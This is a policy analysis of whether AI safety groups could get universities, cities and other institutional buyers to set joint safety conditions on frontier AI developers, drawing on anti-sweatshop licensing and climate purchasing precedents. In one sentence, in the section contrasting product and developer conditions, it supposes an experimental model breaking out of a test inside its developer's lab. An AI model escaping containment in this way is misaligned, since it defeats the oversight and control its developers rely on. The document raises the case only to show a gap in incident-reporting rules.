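# Whether AI safety activists could organize coalitions of institutional AI buyers

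## How institutions buy frontier AI and what a joint safety condition is

A joint safety condition is a purchasing requirement that several large institutional buyers adopt together, covering how an AI company trains, tests, secures or reports on its models. Institutional buyers are universities, city governments, pension funds and large employers that buy AI access under contract for their staff, students or services. The condition would apply to frontier AI developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If enough buyers refused to buy from a developer that fell short, the developer might change its practices to keep their business. Labor and climate campaigners have won changes from suppliers this way, but campaigners on AI risk have barely tried it.

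The most likely organizers are AI safety groups, which campaign mainly about severe harm from advanced AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes two of them, PauseAI and Stop AI, which campaign publicly against the race to build more powerful systems. PauseAI's US branch wants a pause on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). That is far more than any purchasing officer could require in a contract.

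### What the developers sell

The most familiar product is the seat license, which an institution buys for each person who may use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A ChatGPT seat at the University of California, Davis costs $144 a year and includes a weekly allowance of credits for the costlier features, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. Flat fees are giving way to charges based on use. OpenAI told the University of Connecticut that it would charge extra for each use of the advanced models from July 2026, according to UConn's *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026). According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the annual seat fee covers no usage, and the customer pays separately for every token (a unit of text, often part of a word) that the model reads or writes.

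Programmers buy the same models by the token rather than by the seat and connect them to their own software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. List prices are only a starting point, since OpenAI refers its large ChatGPT customers to their own agreements for discounts and other terms.

Institutions also buy frontier models inside other companies' products, sometimes hardly noticing. Microsoft uses Anthropic's Claude for some features of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and treats Anthropic as a "subprocessor", a supplier that works under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft turns some of these suppliers on by default and advises customers to check. A university could therefore be paying for Claude while its only contract is with Microsoft, which resells the model but does not train it and cannot promise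 much about how Anthropic does.

Metering changes what a buyer can threaten in a campaign. An institution with a metered plan and no minimum spend can use a developer's models less next month without breaching its contract, whereas one with prepaid seats has little to withhold until the term ends. But with metering, nobody knows in advance how much money is at stake.

### From need to renewal

The best account of how public bodies buy AI is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. Cities buy AI under the same rules they use for pencils and school buses. For a competitive purchase, a department identifies a need and the city publishes a request for proposals, which states what it wants and what bidders must show. Vendors reply in writing. In one city, a panel of ten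 employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three vendors for a demonstration. The city and the winner sign a contract, usually assembled from templates that each side's lawyers wrote long before. In some places, the city council has to approve the contract.

A buyer may also skip the competition. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes "sole-source" purchases, in which an agency deals with one supplier on the grounds that no other can provide the product. More often, it seems, the sum is too small to require a tender. Johnson and colleagues found employees buying AI subscriptions with government payment cards, signing up for free tools and accepting donated software. In each case the city accepted the vendor's terms unchanged. They conclude that most AI reaches cities by these routes. They base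 this on interviews rather than a count, and their sample leans towards large cities, but the finding is a serious concern for anyone who hopes to influence AI purchases through tenders.

Cities also "piggyback" on cooperative contracts, which one public body negotiates and others may use without a new tender. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, announced one with OpenAI that was due to begin in October 2026 and run for 27 months. It halves the price of metered use, requires no minimum order, and is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. Johnson and colleagues found that cities that piggyback often add no terms of their own. Other buyers are therefore unlikely to add a condition that the lead buyer left out, but any condition in the original contract would reach many customers at once.

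When the contract expires, the buyer has to decide again. Federal agencies had been using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a dollar or less per agency under offers that expired at the end of September 2026. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), warned that the agencies would lose their bargaining power before renewal, because their staff would have built months of work around the tools. Developers also use renewals to change terms, as Anthropic does when it moves customers on older plans to its current metered terms.

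### Where a condition can enter

A safety condition is strictest as a bidding requirement, because a developer that does not meet it cannot win, whatever its price or quality. One city that Johnson and colleagues studied applied such a rule in its internal review of AI purchases. City policy did not accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions about a model's performance, and the IT director dropped a purchase after the vendor gave that answer.

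A scoring criterion is less strict and easier to get colleagues to accept, but a developer can score badly on safety and still win the contract. Suppose evaluators use five equally weighted criteria, one of them safety, on the 1-to-15 scale above. A developer that scores 1 on safety and 14 on each of the other criteria totals 57 and beats a rival that scores 15 on safety and 10 on each of the others, for a total of 55.

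Both of these apply before the contract is signed. A contract clause creates a duty that lasts as long as the contract and gives the buyer a remedy if the developer breaks it. GSA put a new clause for language models into effect in October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause reserves the government's right to test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend its use at any time. The seller is responsible for complying with the clause even when another company trained the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

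An institution already under contract may have to wait until the contract is up for renewal, when it can make renewing depend on what the developer has done in the meantime. The developer does not have to agree to this, but the buyer must be able to leave. Several cities in the interview study could not leave, because the AI features came as part of software they could not do without.

### Conditions on the product and conditions on the developer

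Public buyers now mostly ask about the AI product as they use it. They ask whether the vendor will train on their data, how accurate the answers are and whether errors fall more heavily on some residents than on others. The GovAI Coalition, a partnership of more than 150 US public agencies when Polsky and Doty wrote about it, has a standard form, the AI FactSheet, in which vendors disclose information such as training and test data, performance and bias. The coalition's template contract clauses require vendors to keep the form accurate.

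A condition on the developer's conduct covers what the company does whether or not this buyer uses its models. It might require the developer to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, report serious incidents, or protect its models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a model without the developer's safeguards. It might also require an outside audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework, the published policy that sets which safeguards a model needs based on its capabilities.

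The same phrase can name either kind of condition. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the GSA clause protects the customer by requiring contractors to report a security incident within 72 hours if it may affect government data. The rule would not cover an experimental model that broke out of a test inside the developer's own laboratory and touched no government data, though this is the kind of incident an AI safety group would care about most. Another term comes closer to covering the developer's conduct. It gives contractors seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, but it applies only to the model the government is buying.

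The difference matters first because it affects the compliance cost, meaning everything the developer gives up to meet the condition. A developer can often meet a product condition for one customer without changing the rest of its business. Anthropic, for example, sells processing that stays within the United States at 1.1 times the normal rate for its recent models. Polsky and Doty argue that technology firms cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions, but that looks too strong for a setting of this sort. A conduct condition is harder to limit to one customer. If testing a model before release delays the release, it delays it for every customer. The compliance cost may then bear no relation to what the buyers spend. The benefit also reaches people who bought nothing, which is why an AI safety group would want conduct conditions.

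Compliance with a safety condition is also harder to check. In the Johnson study, one city got no performance figures from its gunshot detector vendor, so city staff devised their own measures and monitored the system themselves. A city can't do the same for the security of a developer's model weights, so it has to rely on the developer's word or on someone with access to the company.

A purchasing office can easily explain why it wants its residents' data kept private, but it will find it harder to explain why a contract for office software should address catastrophic risk. Polsky and Doty observe that national governments lead on that subject, while local ones handle everyday uses of AI. A buyer that depends on a model does have some stake in its developer's conduct, since a bad enough incident could force the developer to withdraw the model. But the stake is indirect, so campaigners would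 have to argue for it.

### Boycotts, shareholder proposals and laws

An institution that sets a purchasing condition stays in the market and announces in advance what developers must do to win its business, so that they can compete for it. In a boycott, by contrast, buyers withdraw their business in protest. If no developer meets the condition, a buyer that holds to it is in effect boycotting them all, and will have to find another way to get its work done.

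Investors, by contrast, can put a shareholder proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and in the United States the result is usually advisory. A pension fund could act as a buyer or as a shareholder, though its shares in a listed company would normally give it more influence than its spending on AI software.

A developer that dislikes a purchasing condition can decline the sale, but a law binds every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that do not want the buyer's business, and the state can punish those that break it. Johnson and colleagues heard that vendors often refused cities' requests, and they ask when direct regulation would be better.

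### The four links

A joint safety condition reduces the risk of severe harm only if four things happen: campaigners persuade an institution to set one, enough institutions adopt the same condition, a developer changes its conduct to keep their business, and that change lowers the risk. Moderate doubt about each step therefore adds up to serious doubt about the result. For illustration, if each step had a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 6 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance, it would be about 41 percent.

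There is a little evidence on the early links, all from product conditions. Persuasion can work. After the interviewers shared educational material with the cities they studied, several joined peer networks or revised their purchasing practices. But the interviewers were academics whom city staff already had reason to trust, and a protest group may be less welcome. Agreement on common wording looks weaker. The GovAI Coalition wrote its templates so that agencies could ask vendors for the same things, but most cities in the study planned to pick the items that mattered most to them.

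The record on the third link is poor. Vendors often refused to complete the FactSheet or answer basic questions, citing intellectual property, and many of the purchases went ahead anyway. Even the federal government, which has far more money to spend, made concessions. After industry criticism, GSA narrowed its clause to cover only purchases where a language model is a "material feature" (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). However, the final text gives the government a broader right to suspend a model than the June draft did.

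The fourth link is a question about AI risk rather than purchasing. A developer might publish a test report without changing what it releases, or secure its weights well when the danger lies elsewhere. Buyers can also ask for the wrong thing. The first draft of GSA's AI clause, from March 2026, would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests based on their developers' own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. If developers had complied, a purchasing condition would have removed safeguards.

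## What labor campaigns won through universities and public buyers

The closest precedent for a joint condition is the campaign over college sportswear. American universities license their names and logos to brands such as Nike and adidas, which sell the clothing and pay the university a royalty. Contractors in poorer countries do most of the sewing. In the late 1990s, students realized that universities could write labor standards into their licensing contracts.

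United Students Against Sweatshops (USAS), a network of campus groups, led the campaign for college codes of conduct. *Speaking with a Unified Voice* (Carnegie Council, 2000), by a USAS member at Brown University, recounts its early history. Duke and Brown passed the first two codes in the spring of 1998, and by October 2000 more than 200 colleges had one. Each college sent its code to its licensees, which had to sign or lose their contracts, and most signed. But most of the original codes left out women's rights, the right to organize, a living wage and the disclosure of factory addresses. Administrators said these provisions were unrealistic or, for the living wage, impossible to calculate. After a year or so of sit-ins and rallies, most codes recognized women's rights and the right to organize, and companies had begun to disclose factory addresses.

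Signing required little of the brands in practice, since hardly anyone was checking. The Fair Labor Association, which grew out of a Clinton administration initiative with the apparel industry, offered inspections, but it let each company choose and hire its own accredited monitor. USAS wanted a monitor that the brands did not control. In 2000 students, university administrators and labor experts founded the Worker Rights Consortium. Persuading universities to join took another round of protest, including a ten-day hunger strike at Purdue and an occupation at the University of Wisconsin that ended in 54 arrests. By that October the consortium had 58 members.

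The Fair Labor Association, the industry-backed alternative, continued to attract universities that wanted an easier standard. *Pitt and the Worker Rights Consortium* (Wooley 2013), a student paper arguing for affiliation with the consortium, reports that University of Pittsburgh administrators saw no need to join because they were satisfied with the Fair Labor Association, where brands held a third of the board seats. AI companies could give buyers a similar way to avoid a stricter standard by sponsoring their own safety certificate.

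### How the consortium enforces a code

According to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a university that affiliates with the consortium must adopt a code of conduct and work to put it into its licenses. It must also have its licensees list every factory that makes its goods, with quarterly updates, and pay an annual fee. The university can write its own code as long as it covers the basics. The consortium's *Model Code* also requires a living wage and free access to employees for union organizers. A licensee has six months to comply after receiving the code and must assure the university in writing every year that it complies or is fixing any violations.

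Most investigations begin with a complaint. The consortium and local organizations teach workers their rights under the codes and how to complain confidentially. According to *Workers Rights Consortium and University Logos* (Chavez, 2007), the board opens a case only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious violation and substantial grounds to think the affected workers want an investigation. The investigating team must include someone from the region. The consortium usually gives the brand a chance to correct the problem before publishing its findings and sending them to the universities. If the violation continues, the model code allows a university to make the brand drop the factory, or to end the brand's license on 30 days' notice. The consortium can only recommend these steps.

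In January 2001, for example, four workers at the Kukdong factory in Mexico complained to the consortium, whose investigators found child labor, physical abuse and rancid food. After they published their findings, Nike and Reebok intervened, and the factory rehired workers it had fired for striking and began negotiating with an independent union. Other employers escaped accountability. In July 2004 the T-shirt maker Gildan closed a factory in Honduras just before two monitoring bodies were due to publish reports on it, giving economic reasons that neither body could disprove.

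The consortium's structure kept brands out of its governance and funding. Pozen (2011), writing as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describes a board with five seats each for USAS, the universities and independent labor experts. The board now has 18 seats, split the same way. Each university paid 1 percent of its licensing revenue, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000. About 181 schools were affiliated in 2011. University fees supply about 65 percent of a budget of roughly $2 million, and the consortium accepts no money from companies or unions. This small budget supports a permanent staff of investigators, which mattered because the students who won the codes soon graduated.

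But a university could join, pay its fee and then do nothing with the reports. The Nation's *Colleges Aren't Enforcing Their Own Anti-Sweatshop Policies* cites the failed policies of the State University of New York. The two best-documented victories came when students pressed many universities at once over the same brand.

### Russell Athletic

In 2007 workers at two Honduran factories owned by Russell Athletic alleged that the company had fired many of them for choosing a union, according to Labor Notes' *Reining in Russell*. Russell later closed one of the plants, Jerzees de Honduras, where the workers had organized. The Worker Rights Consortium investigated and reported to the universities. During a yearlong campaign, more than 100 universities cut their business ties with Russell, by the consortium's count.

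Russell gave in on November 14, 2009. It agreed to open a new factory nearby and rehire 1,200 former workers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Nova (2009) told the universities in *Russell and Union Conclude Historic Agreement* that the company had also recognized the union, promised to pay into a welfare fund for the workers and accepted outside oversight. According to Labor Notes, Russell and its parent company, Fruit of the Loom, also agreed not to interfere with organizing at seven more factories.

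Scott Nova, the consortium's director, called the universities' part in this "pivotal", but he was writing to thank them, and the Honduran union and the press had also put pressure on the company. Still, Russell probably would not have reopened a plant it had just shut if it had not lost so many licenses. A USAS organizer told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no earlier case of anyone reversing a company's decision. Russell's ownership of the factories also helped, because the company could not blame a contractor.

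### adidas and PT Kizone

When the Indonesian factory PT Kizone closed in 2011, its 2,664 workers were legally entitled to about $3.1 million in severance and related pay. Nike had already paid severance itself after a similar dispute over two Honduran factories, and Wooley reports that it alerted the consortium to Kizone and promptly paid a share. Adidas refused to pay. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Adidas lawsuit re University of Wisconsin*, it argued that it had stopped using the factory before the closure and was not responsible for a supplier's breach of the law.

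Duda's *Adidas Expelled from Cornell* reports that Cornell ended its contract with adidas on October 1, 2012. Clean Clothes Campaign's *US university dumps adidas* (2012) called it the first contract adidas had lost over sweatshop abuse. Oberlin cut ties with adidas within weeks, according to Salon's *Universities dump Adidas over labor abuses* (2012), and The Cornell Daily Sun (2013) reported that Cornell students helped others press their own administrators. The University of Wisconsin, which had an $11 million sponsorship agreement with adidas, instead asked a court to rule that the company had broken its code. Students there accused the chancellor of stalling.

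In April 2013 adidas settled with the workers' union and insisted on keeping the terms secret, even from the universities whose code was at issue. *Distribution of Funds to PT Kizone Workers* (Nova and Champagne, 2013) describes how the consortium estimated the payment anyway. Its investigators asked 31 workers collecting their money at the union office how much they had received. The union was dividing the money in proportion to what each worker was owed, so each had received roughly the same share of that amount, about a third. From this the consortium estimated that adidas had paid $1.02 million. Together with earlier payments, the workers had received about four-fifths of what they were legally owed. (The paper gives 82 percent, but its figures in rupiah come to 79.) The consortium treated the case as resolved, partly because the union was satisfied and partly because the consortium expected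 more money to follow.

This is weaker evidence than the Russell case that losing licenses pressures companies, because the union had joined Wisconsin's lawsuit and the settlement ended it. Adidas may have been as worried about the lawsuit as about Cornell. But the lawsuit also rested on the license, so a purchasing-style condition helped produce the settlement either way. Adidas resisted for a long time even though the payment was less than a tenth of the value of its agreement with Wisconsin alone, so it was probably more concerned about becoming liable for its contractors' debts everywhere else.

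The consortium has continued to recover money this way. The Ford Foundation credits the consortium's approach with winning more than $150 million in unpaid wages and severance. The foundation also describes a binding agreement against sexual harassment at two factories in Central Java, which brands must uphold because of their university licenses.

### The Designated Suppliers Program

Factories that improved after these victories tended to lose business. *Social Labeling and Supply Chain Reform* (Nova and Kline, 2018) describes the case of BJ&B, a cap factory in the Dominican Republic that once employed as many as 3,000 people. Its workers won a union contract in 2003 with pay above the legal minimum. Brands began cutting their orders soon afterwards, the owner moved production to Bangladesh and Vietnam, and the plant closed in 2007. Nova and Kline describe similar losses of orders at improved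 factories in Kenya and Thailand. Brands were asking suppliers for both better conditions and lower prices, and suppliers that made serious improvements could not lower their prices as well. Universities could do little about this because their goods were "only a small fraction of total production in each factory" (*Campus Breakthrough on Sweatshop Labor*, The Nation).

In 2005 USAS and the consortium proposed changing how the brands bought clothing. *The Designated Suppliers Program*, as revised in September 2006, would have required brands to source 25 percent of a university's clothing from approved factories in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 75 percent from the third. An approved factory would have to pay a living wage and respect its workers' right to organize. In return, the brand would have to sign a contract of at least three years and pay a price high enough to cover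 the cost of meeting those standards. An arbitrator would settle disagreements between brand and factory about the price. University goods would also have to make up more than half of each factory's output, to give the universities the influence they had lacked at BJ&B.

Baker & Miller's *Designated Suppliers Program for University-Licensed Products* (2011), the consortium's request for antitrust clearance, estimated that paying a living wage would raise retail prices by only 1 to 6 percent. It put the living wage at about three times prevailing pay, but labor at only 1 to 3 percent of the retail price of a garment sewn in a developing country. These estimates came from the consortium, which was trying to win approval.

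Many universities supported the program, but it appears never to have taken effect at any of them. Chavez counted 31 that had signed on by 2007. In 2011 about forty universities, less than a quarter of the consortium's affiliates, told the consortium they would consider the program if the Justice Department cleared it, though none was obliged to go ahead. Nova and Kline reported around 2012, as the program's one offshoot entered its third year, that the program itself had still not been implemented.

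Legal doubt delayed the Designated Suppliers Program more than anything else. The Justice Department declined to clear the program in January 2008, as Nova (2008) told the universities in *Designated Suppliers Program*. The department did not say until December 2011 that it had no plans to challenge the program, and by then the first student organizers had long since graduated.

The brands also firmly opposed the program, and Baker & Miller suggest a reason. A sports brand that paid a living wage for college clothing and advertised it would have to explain why it did not do so for everything else it sold. The Fair Labor Association's *Issues and Comments on the Designated Supplier Program (DSP)* raised further questions, including how the program would work in countries that ban independent unions. According to In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose*, no factory could meet the standard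 when it was proposed, mainly because none paid a living wage.

Even after legal clearance, the hardest problem was still getting enough universities to join. An approved factory needed orders from many universities to fill its production lines, and Baker & Miller acknowledged that the schools' interests were "interdependent". Yet in the program they described to the government, every school decided alone. Nova (2012), in *Model DSP Code of Conduct Language*, accordingly advised universities not to coordinate when dealing with their licensees, while warning that the program needed enough volume to sustain its factories. The first school to adopt the program would have faced all of the brands' resistance with no assurance that another would follow.

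In 2010, the licensee Knights Apparel launched an offshoot, the clothing label Alta Gracia, in the old BJ&B building. It employed about 130 people at more than three times the legal minimum wage and priced its shirts the same as or slightly below comparable brands. First-year orders did not fill the factory, so Knights moved other work there at a loss. After its second year, the label was commercially competitive. Alta Gracia showed that a factory could pay a living wage without charging students more, at least for a time and with an owner willing to accept lower profits. Nova called it "a pilot project, not a comprehensive solution" in the International Labor Rights Forum's *Different Anti-sweatshop Strategy Wins Breakthrough*.

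### Electronics Watch

European public bodies have tried something closer to what an AI coalition would do, because they buy technology rather than license a logo. Electronics Watch, founded in 2015, monitors working conditions in the factories and mines used to produce the computers and other equipment they buy. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500 affiliates in 14 countries across Europe and Australia, according to the organization's *Our 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

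Like the apparel system, Electronics Watch starts by finding out where goods come from. Its affiliates ask their suppliers to name the production sites, and more than twice as many did so in 2024 as in 2023 (Electronics Watch, 2025). In 2024 it monitored 36 factories and 8 mines with more than 200,000 workers in total, relying largely on what the workers reported. Resellers supplied 62 percent of the factory data that affiliates received. This is encouraging for AI buyers, many of whom also deal with a reseller, because it shows that customers can get information about a manufacturer they have no contract with. But a reseller can pass on a list of addresses much more easily than a promise about how the manufacturer behaves.

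The results for workers are real but partial. In 2024, monitors at the Tripod factory in Wuxi, China, found sexual harassment of a student worker, excessive hours, wage deductions and unfair recruitment. According to Electronics Watch, management immediately accepted the findings and reported corrective steps, but did not address the excessive hours. These were probably the most expensive problem to fix, since shorter hours mean either less output or more staff.

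Participation is also low relative to membership. Forty public authorities took part in a working group or collective action in 2024, and the body now has over 1,500 affiliates. A campaigner could likewise recruit many AI buyers and find that only a few dozen do any of the work.

### Owning the logo and paying the bill

The sportswear campaign had an advantage that buyers of AI lack. Only Cornell can license its name, so when it ends a brand's license, that brand can no longer sell Cornell clothing to anyone, including students, alumni and football fans who have never heard of the dispute. The university's leverage comes from other people's spending. Most universities license several brands at the same royalty rate, according to Baker & Miller, so a rival can take over much of the lost business.

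A university gives up very little by dropping a sportswear brand, but its staff and students would immediately feel the loss of an AI tool. Suppose a brand sells $5 million of clothing a year under a university's name and pays a 10 percent royalty. Ending the license costs the brand $5 million in sales and the university at most $500,000, and much less once other brands replace those sales. If the same university cancels a $500,000-a-year AI subscription, the developer loses $500,000, while the university saves that money but loses a service it presumably valued more. It could switch to another frontier AI developer if one met the university's condition.

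This probably overstates the difference somewhat. Developers that sold to federal agencies for a dollar or less evidently wanted something besides the fee, perhaps users who would keep using the product or a respectable name on their customer list. A university can offer some of the same benefits, which developers cannot easily get elsewhere. But an AI company does not need Cornell's name on its product the way a company selling Cornell sweatshirts does.

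The apparel monitors also had sources that a buyer of AI would lack. The consortium had a list of factory addresses, workers who knew what was happening inside and wanted it to stop, and often a legal figure for what those workers were owed. With these sources, it could estimate a secret settlement from 31 conversations outside a union office. If a frontier AI developer kept its safety tests secret, a buyer could not piece together the results by interviewing outsiders who had each received a share of them. The developer's employees might know the results, but they are not usually the ones being harmed, and no ministry has calculated how much testing is enough.

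Labor demands were also relatively cheap to meet. Nova and Kline estimate that doubling garment workers' wages would raise retail prices by only about 1 to 2 percent, and they put Nike's annual revenue at $21 billion. Adidas settled for about $1 million. A safety condition that delayed a new AI model by a month could cost its developer far more.

Apparel companies gave in only to some demands. They paid a fixed sum or reopened a plant after investigators had shown that a named company had broken a code it had accepted. But they blocked the Designated Suppliers Program, which would have changed how they did business, even though it would have added only a few percent to the price of a shirt. This record suggests that an AI safety group would achieve more by holding a developer to a promise it has already published, such as its safety framework, than by asking it to change how it develops models.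 That goal is modest, yet apparel campaigns took 11 years to get from the first codes to the Russell agreement.

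## What climate campaigns won through public purchasing

The Buy Clean California Act of 2017 bars state agencies from building with steel, glass or insulation whose manufacture released more greenhouse gas than a published limit. The Carbon Leadership Forum, a research group that studies emissions from building materials, calls it the first policy of its type in the United States. While sportswear campaigners had to win over universities one at a time, this single law bound both of California's public university systems and its transportation, water and prison departments.

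The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of environmental groups and labor unions, conceived the campaign, according to Sierra Club's *Pushing California to buy clean for the climate*. Sierra Club members met legislators in their districts and, once the bill had passed, sent Governor Jerry Brown more than 5,000 messages. Sierra Club wrote *A nail biter in Sacramento* (2017) while waiting to see if he would sign it.

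The campaign also had allies who stood to profit from it. A California State Assembly committee listed Gerdau Steel and a concrete company as supporters, alongside the Natural Resources Defense Council. According to the Sierra Club, California's manufacturers were already among the least polluting in the world, so a limit would mostly hurt their competitors. In Capital & Main's *California bill would bring climate change battle to state construction projects*, one supplier complained of being "underbid by a nickel." Nearly every major union supported the bill, which promised to bring back work that had gone out of state or overseas.

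### How California set its limits

Manufacturers use an environmental product declaration, a public report of the emissions from making a product, to show that they comply. According to the California Department of General Services' *Buy Clean California Act Legislative Report* (2022), each type of product has its own rules for what to count and how old the data may be. An analyst follows those rules to add up the emissions from extracting the raw materials, transporting them to the factory and making the product. A third party verifies the total before publication. For steel, the total is given in kilograms of carbon dioxide per metric ton, with other greenhouse gases converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

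The department had to set each limit at the industry average. Too few individual factories had declarations to average, so it used the averages that trade associations had published. The association for concrete reinforcing bar had data from 24 plants, which made three-quarters of the US supply. Its average was 920 kilograms of carbon dioxide for the steel that goes into a ton of finished bar. About 3 percent of the steel is wasted in cutting and bending, so the department divided by 1.03 and set the limit at 890 kilograms per ton of steel. For steel beams, the association's average covered three manufacturers, which made 90 percent of the domestic supply. A common limit is therefore possible even in a market about as concentrated as frontier AI.

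An average is a lenient limit, because much of the industry already meets it. If a few very dirty mills pull the average up, most producers may pass. *Lessons Learned from California Buy Clean* (Cox and Milko, 2022) reports that climate groups told the state the limits were too weak to make much difference. Their objections delayed enforcement by a year, but the final limits were still industry averages. This was mainly the fault of the law, since an independent team working from the same wording and data reached conclusions similar to the department's in Carbon Leadership Forum's *A Proposed Methodology for Assigning Industry-Average GWP Values*. The limits were tougher on importers, since the averages covered only domestic production and foreign steel is generally dirtier.

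The bill originally called for limits by January 2019, according to LegiPlex (2017). The department published them in January 2022, and they applied to contracts awarded from that July, nearly five years after Brown signed the act.

### What Buy Clean changed

The department reviews the limits every three years and can only lower them. The California Department of General Services' *Buy Clean California Act* lists the limits in force, which reflect the first review. Figures are in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, per metric ton for steel and glass and per square meter for insulation of a standard thermal resistance.

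| Material | Date of the industry data behind the first limit | Limit from 2022 | Limit from 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing bar | August 2017 | 890 | 755 | −15% |
| Mineral wool, light | November 2018 | 3.33 | 2.68 | −20% |
| Mineral wool, heavy | November 2018 | 8.16 | 6.82 | −16% |
| Flat glass | December 2019 | 1,430 | 1,430 | none |
| Hot-rolled steel sections | January 2021 | 1,010 | 1,010 | none |
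| Steel plate | January 2021 | 1,490 | 1,490 | none |
| Hollow steel sections | July 2021 | 1,710 | 1,710 | none |

These cuts don't show that the act made factories cleaner. Only the limits based on the oldest data fell, so the department may partly have been catching up with improvements made before the act took effect. A factory's declared emissions can change even when its methods don't. The department notes that a plant running below capacity emits more per ton, and that one revision of the steel rules would have shifted the results by 2 to 3 percent. Manufacturers could also comply by selling the output of their cleanest mills to California and the rest elsewhere.

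Legislators asked for a report on the act's effectiveness by July 2023, according to Public.Law's *Public Contract Code section 3505*. The limits had applied to new contracts for only a year by then, so there can't have been many finished projects to study.

The act also leaves out cement and concrete, as Cox and Milko point out, though cement alone accounts for about 8 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Its glass limit covers only unprocessed glass, but most glass in construction projects has been tempered, coated or otherwise processed. City and county governments are exempt, according to JD Supra. State agencies can also claim exemptions, for instance when there is only one supplier or when complying would add cost or time, according to a California Energy Commission presentation. Each agency is responsible for its own compliance.

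Legislative analysts had warned that the act might add millions of dollars to project costs. The cost exemption makes that less likely, because an agency facing a much higher bid can ask to be excused, but it also weakens the pressure on suppliers.

Contracting officers do the checking, and Cox and Milko say they have become auditors of their suppliers' paperwork. International standards exist for measuring emissions, but one organization that publishes declarations still supplied wrong data for an industry average. If nobody had noticed, the resulting limit would have stood for three years.

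The clearest success of Buy Clean is that other governments copied it. By 2022, Washington, Oregon, Colorado, Minnesota, New York and New Jersey had advanced similar or related policies, and the Biden administration had created a task force to plan a federal version. The Sierra Club also worked to spread the idea, and one organizer was preparing a kit for activists who wanted to take Buy Clean to their own city or county (Sierra Club, 2018).

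### Cities that pledged together

C40, a network of large cities that work together on climate change, has organized joint purchasing pledges. In October 2017 the mayors of twelve cities, including London, Paris and Los Angeles, promised to buy only zero-emission buses from 2025, according to Electric Cars Report's *Mayors of 12 major cities commit to create green and healthy streets* (2017). The signatories later grew to 35.

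About half of the 35 cities that signed the pledge kept it when the deadline came. C40 (2025) reports that 57 percent of signatory cities did, and C40's *Accelerating zero-emission mobility transformations* reports that 16 did. Sixteen is 57 percent of the 28 signatories that were C40 members (C40, 2024), but 46 percent of all 35. That is still a good result for a voluntary pledge, and far better than the participation rate at Electronics Watch. It helped that the mayors gave bus makers more than seven years' notice and that anyone can check whether a city has bought a diesel bus.

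It is harder to say how many of these cities would have switched anyway. NewClimate Institute's *Zero emission vehicles declaration* (2026) looks at a pledge on car sales, rather than purchasing, that Chile signed in 2021. Chile had announced the same target for itself a month earlier, and the institute concludes that domestic politics mainly drove what followed. Mayors may also prefer to sign pledges they already expect to keep.

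C40's pledge on construction has gone less well. C40 announced the first four signatories in *Oslo, Los Angeles, Mexico City, Budapest Commit to Clean Construction*, and five years later there were eight. Many more cities are interested than are willing to commit. C40's head of clean construction said in a World Economic Forum (2024) release that the network was working with more than 45 cities.

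The signatories' most concrete promise, as worded in C40's *Clean Construction Accelerator* (2022), was to approve by 2025 at least one flagship project with net zero emissions from both the building's operation and its materials. C40 (2025) reports that 88 percent have approved a pilot, but that count includes projects whose materials have only "low" emissions. C40's overall progress report (2025) gives 60 percent for what seems to be the same measure. Even a city that has fully kept the promise may not have changed any of its other tenders. The cities blame shortages of staff and money, and in some places nobody sells heavy electric machinery. They also cite a belief that low-carbon materials cost more, which C40 says is often untrue.

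Oslo got further by also lobbying the national government alongside other Norwegian cities. In 2025, municipalities gained the legal power to require electric machinery on private building sites as well as public ones.

### Whether private buyers follow

Public purchasing would be more powerful if it also changed what private customers bought. The best evidence that it can comes from *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), which studied California cities between 2001 and 2008. Some of these cities required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, nearly always LEED, a certification run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. These requirements did not apply to private developers.

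Cities that adopt such a policy tend to be richer and greener already, so a simple comparison with other cities would exaggerate its effect. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses on the road, which they used as a measure of environmental taste. They dropped the state's four largest cities because no others were comparable. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and support for environmental ballot measures.

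For each year that a city had the policy, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification than in the matched cities. That is nearly 30 percent of the 7.4 buildings that the cities averaged over the whole period. Cities that bordered an adopter but had no policy of their own also saw an increase, of about 12 percent by the same kind of comparison. Planning officials in the adopting cities had no say over permits in neighboring cities, so it is less likely that the increases came simply from officials favoring green projects.

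The result is less certain when Simcoe and Toffel follow the cities over time. Private registrations still rose faster in adopting cities after the policy began, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample included only 26 adopting cities. The effect on the larger group of neighboring cities remained statistically significant.

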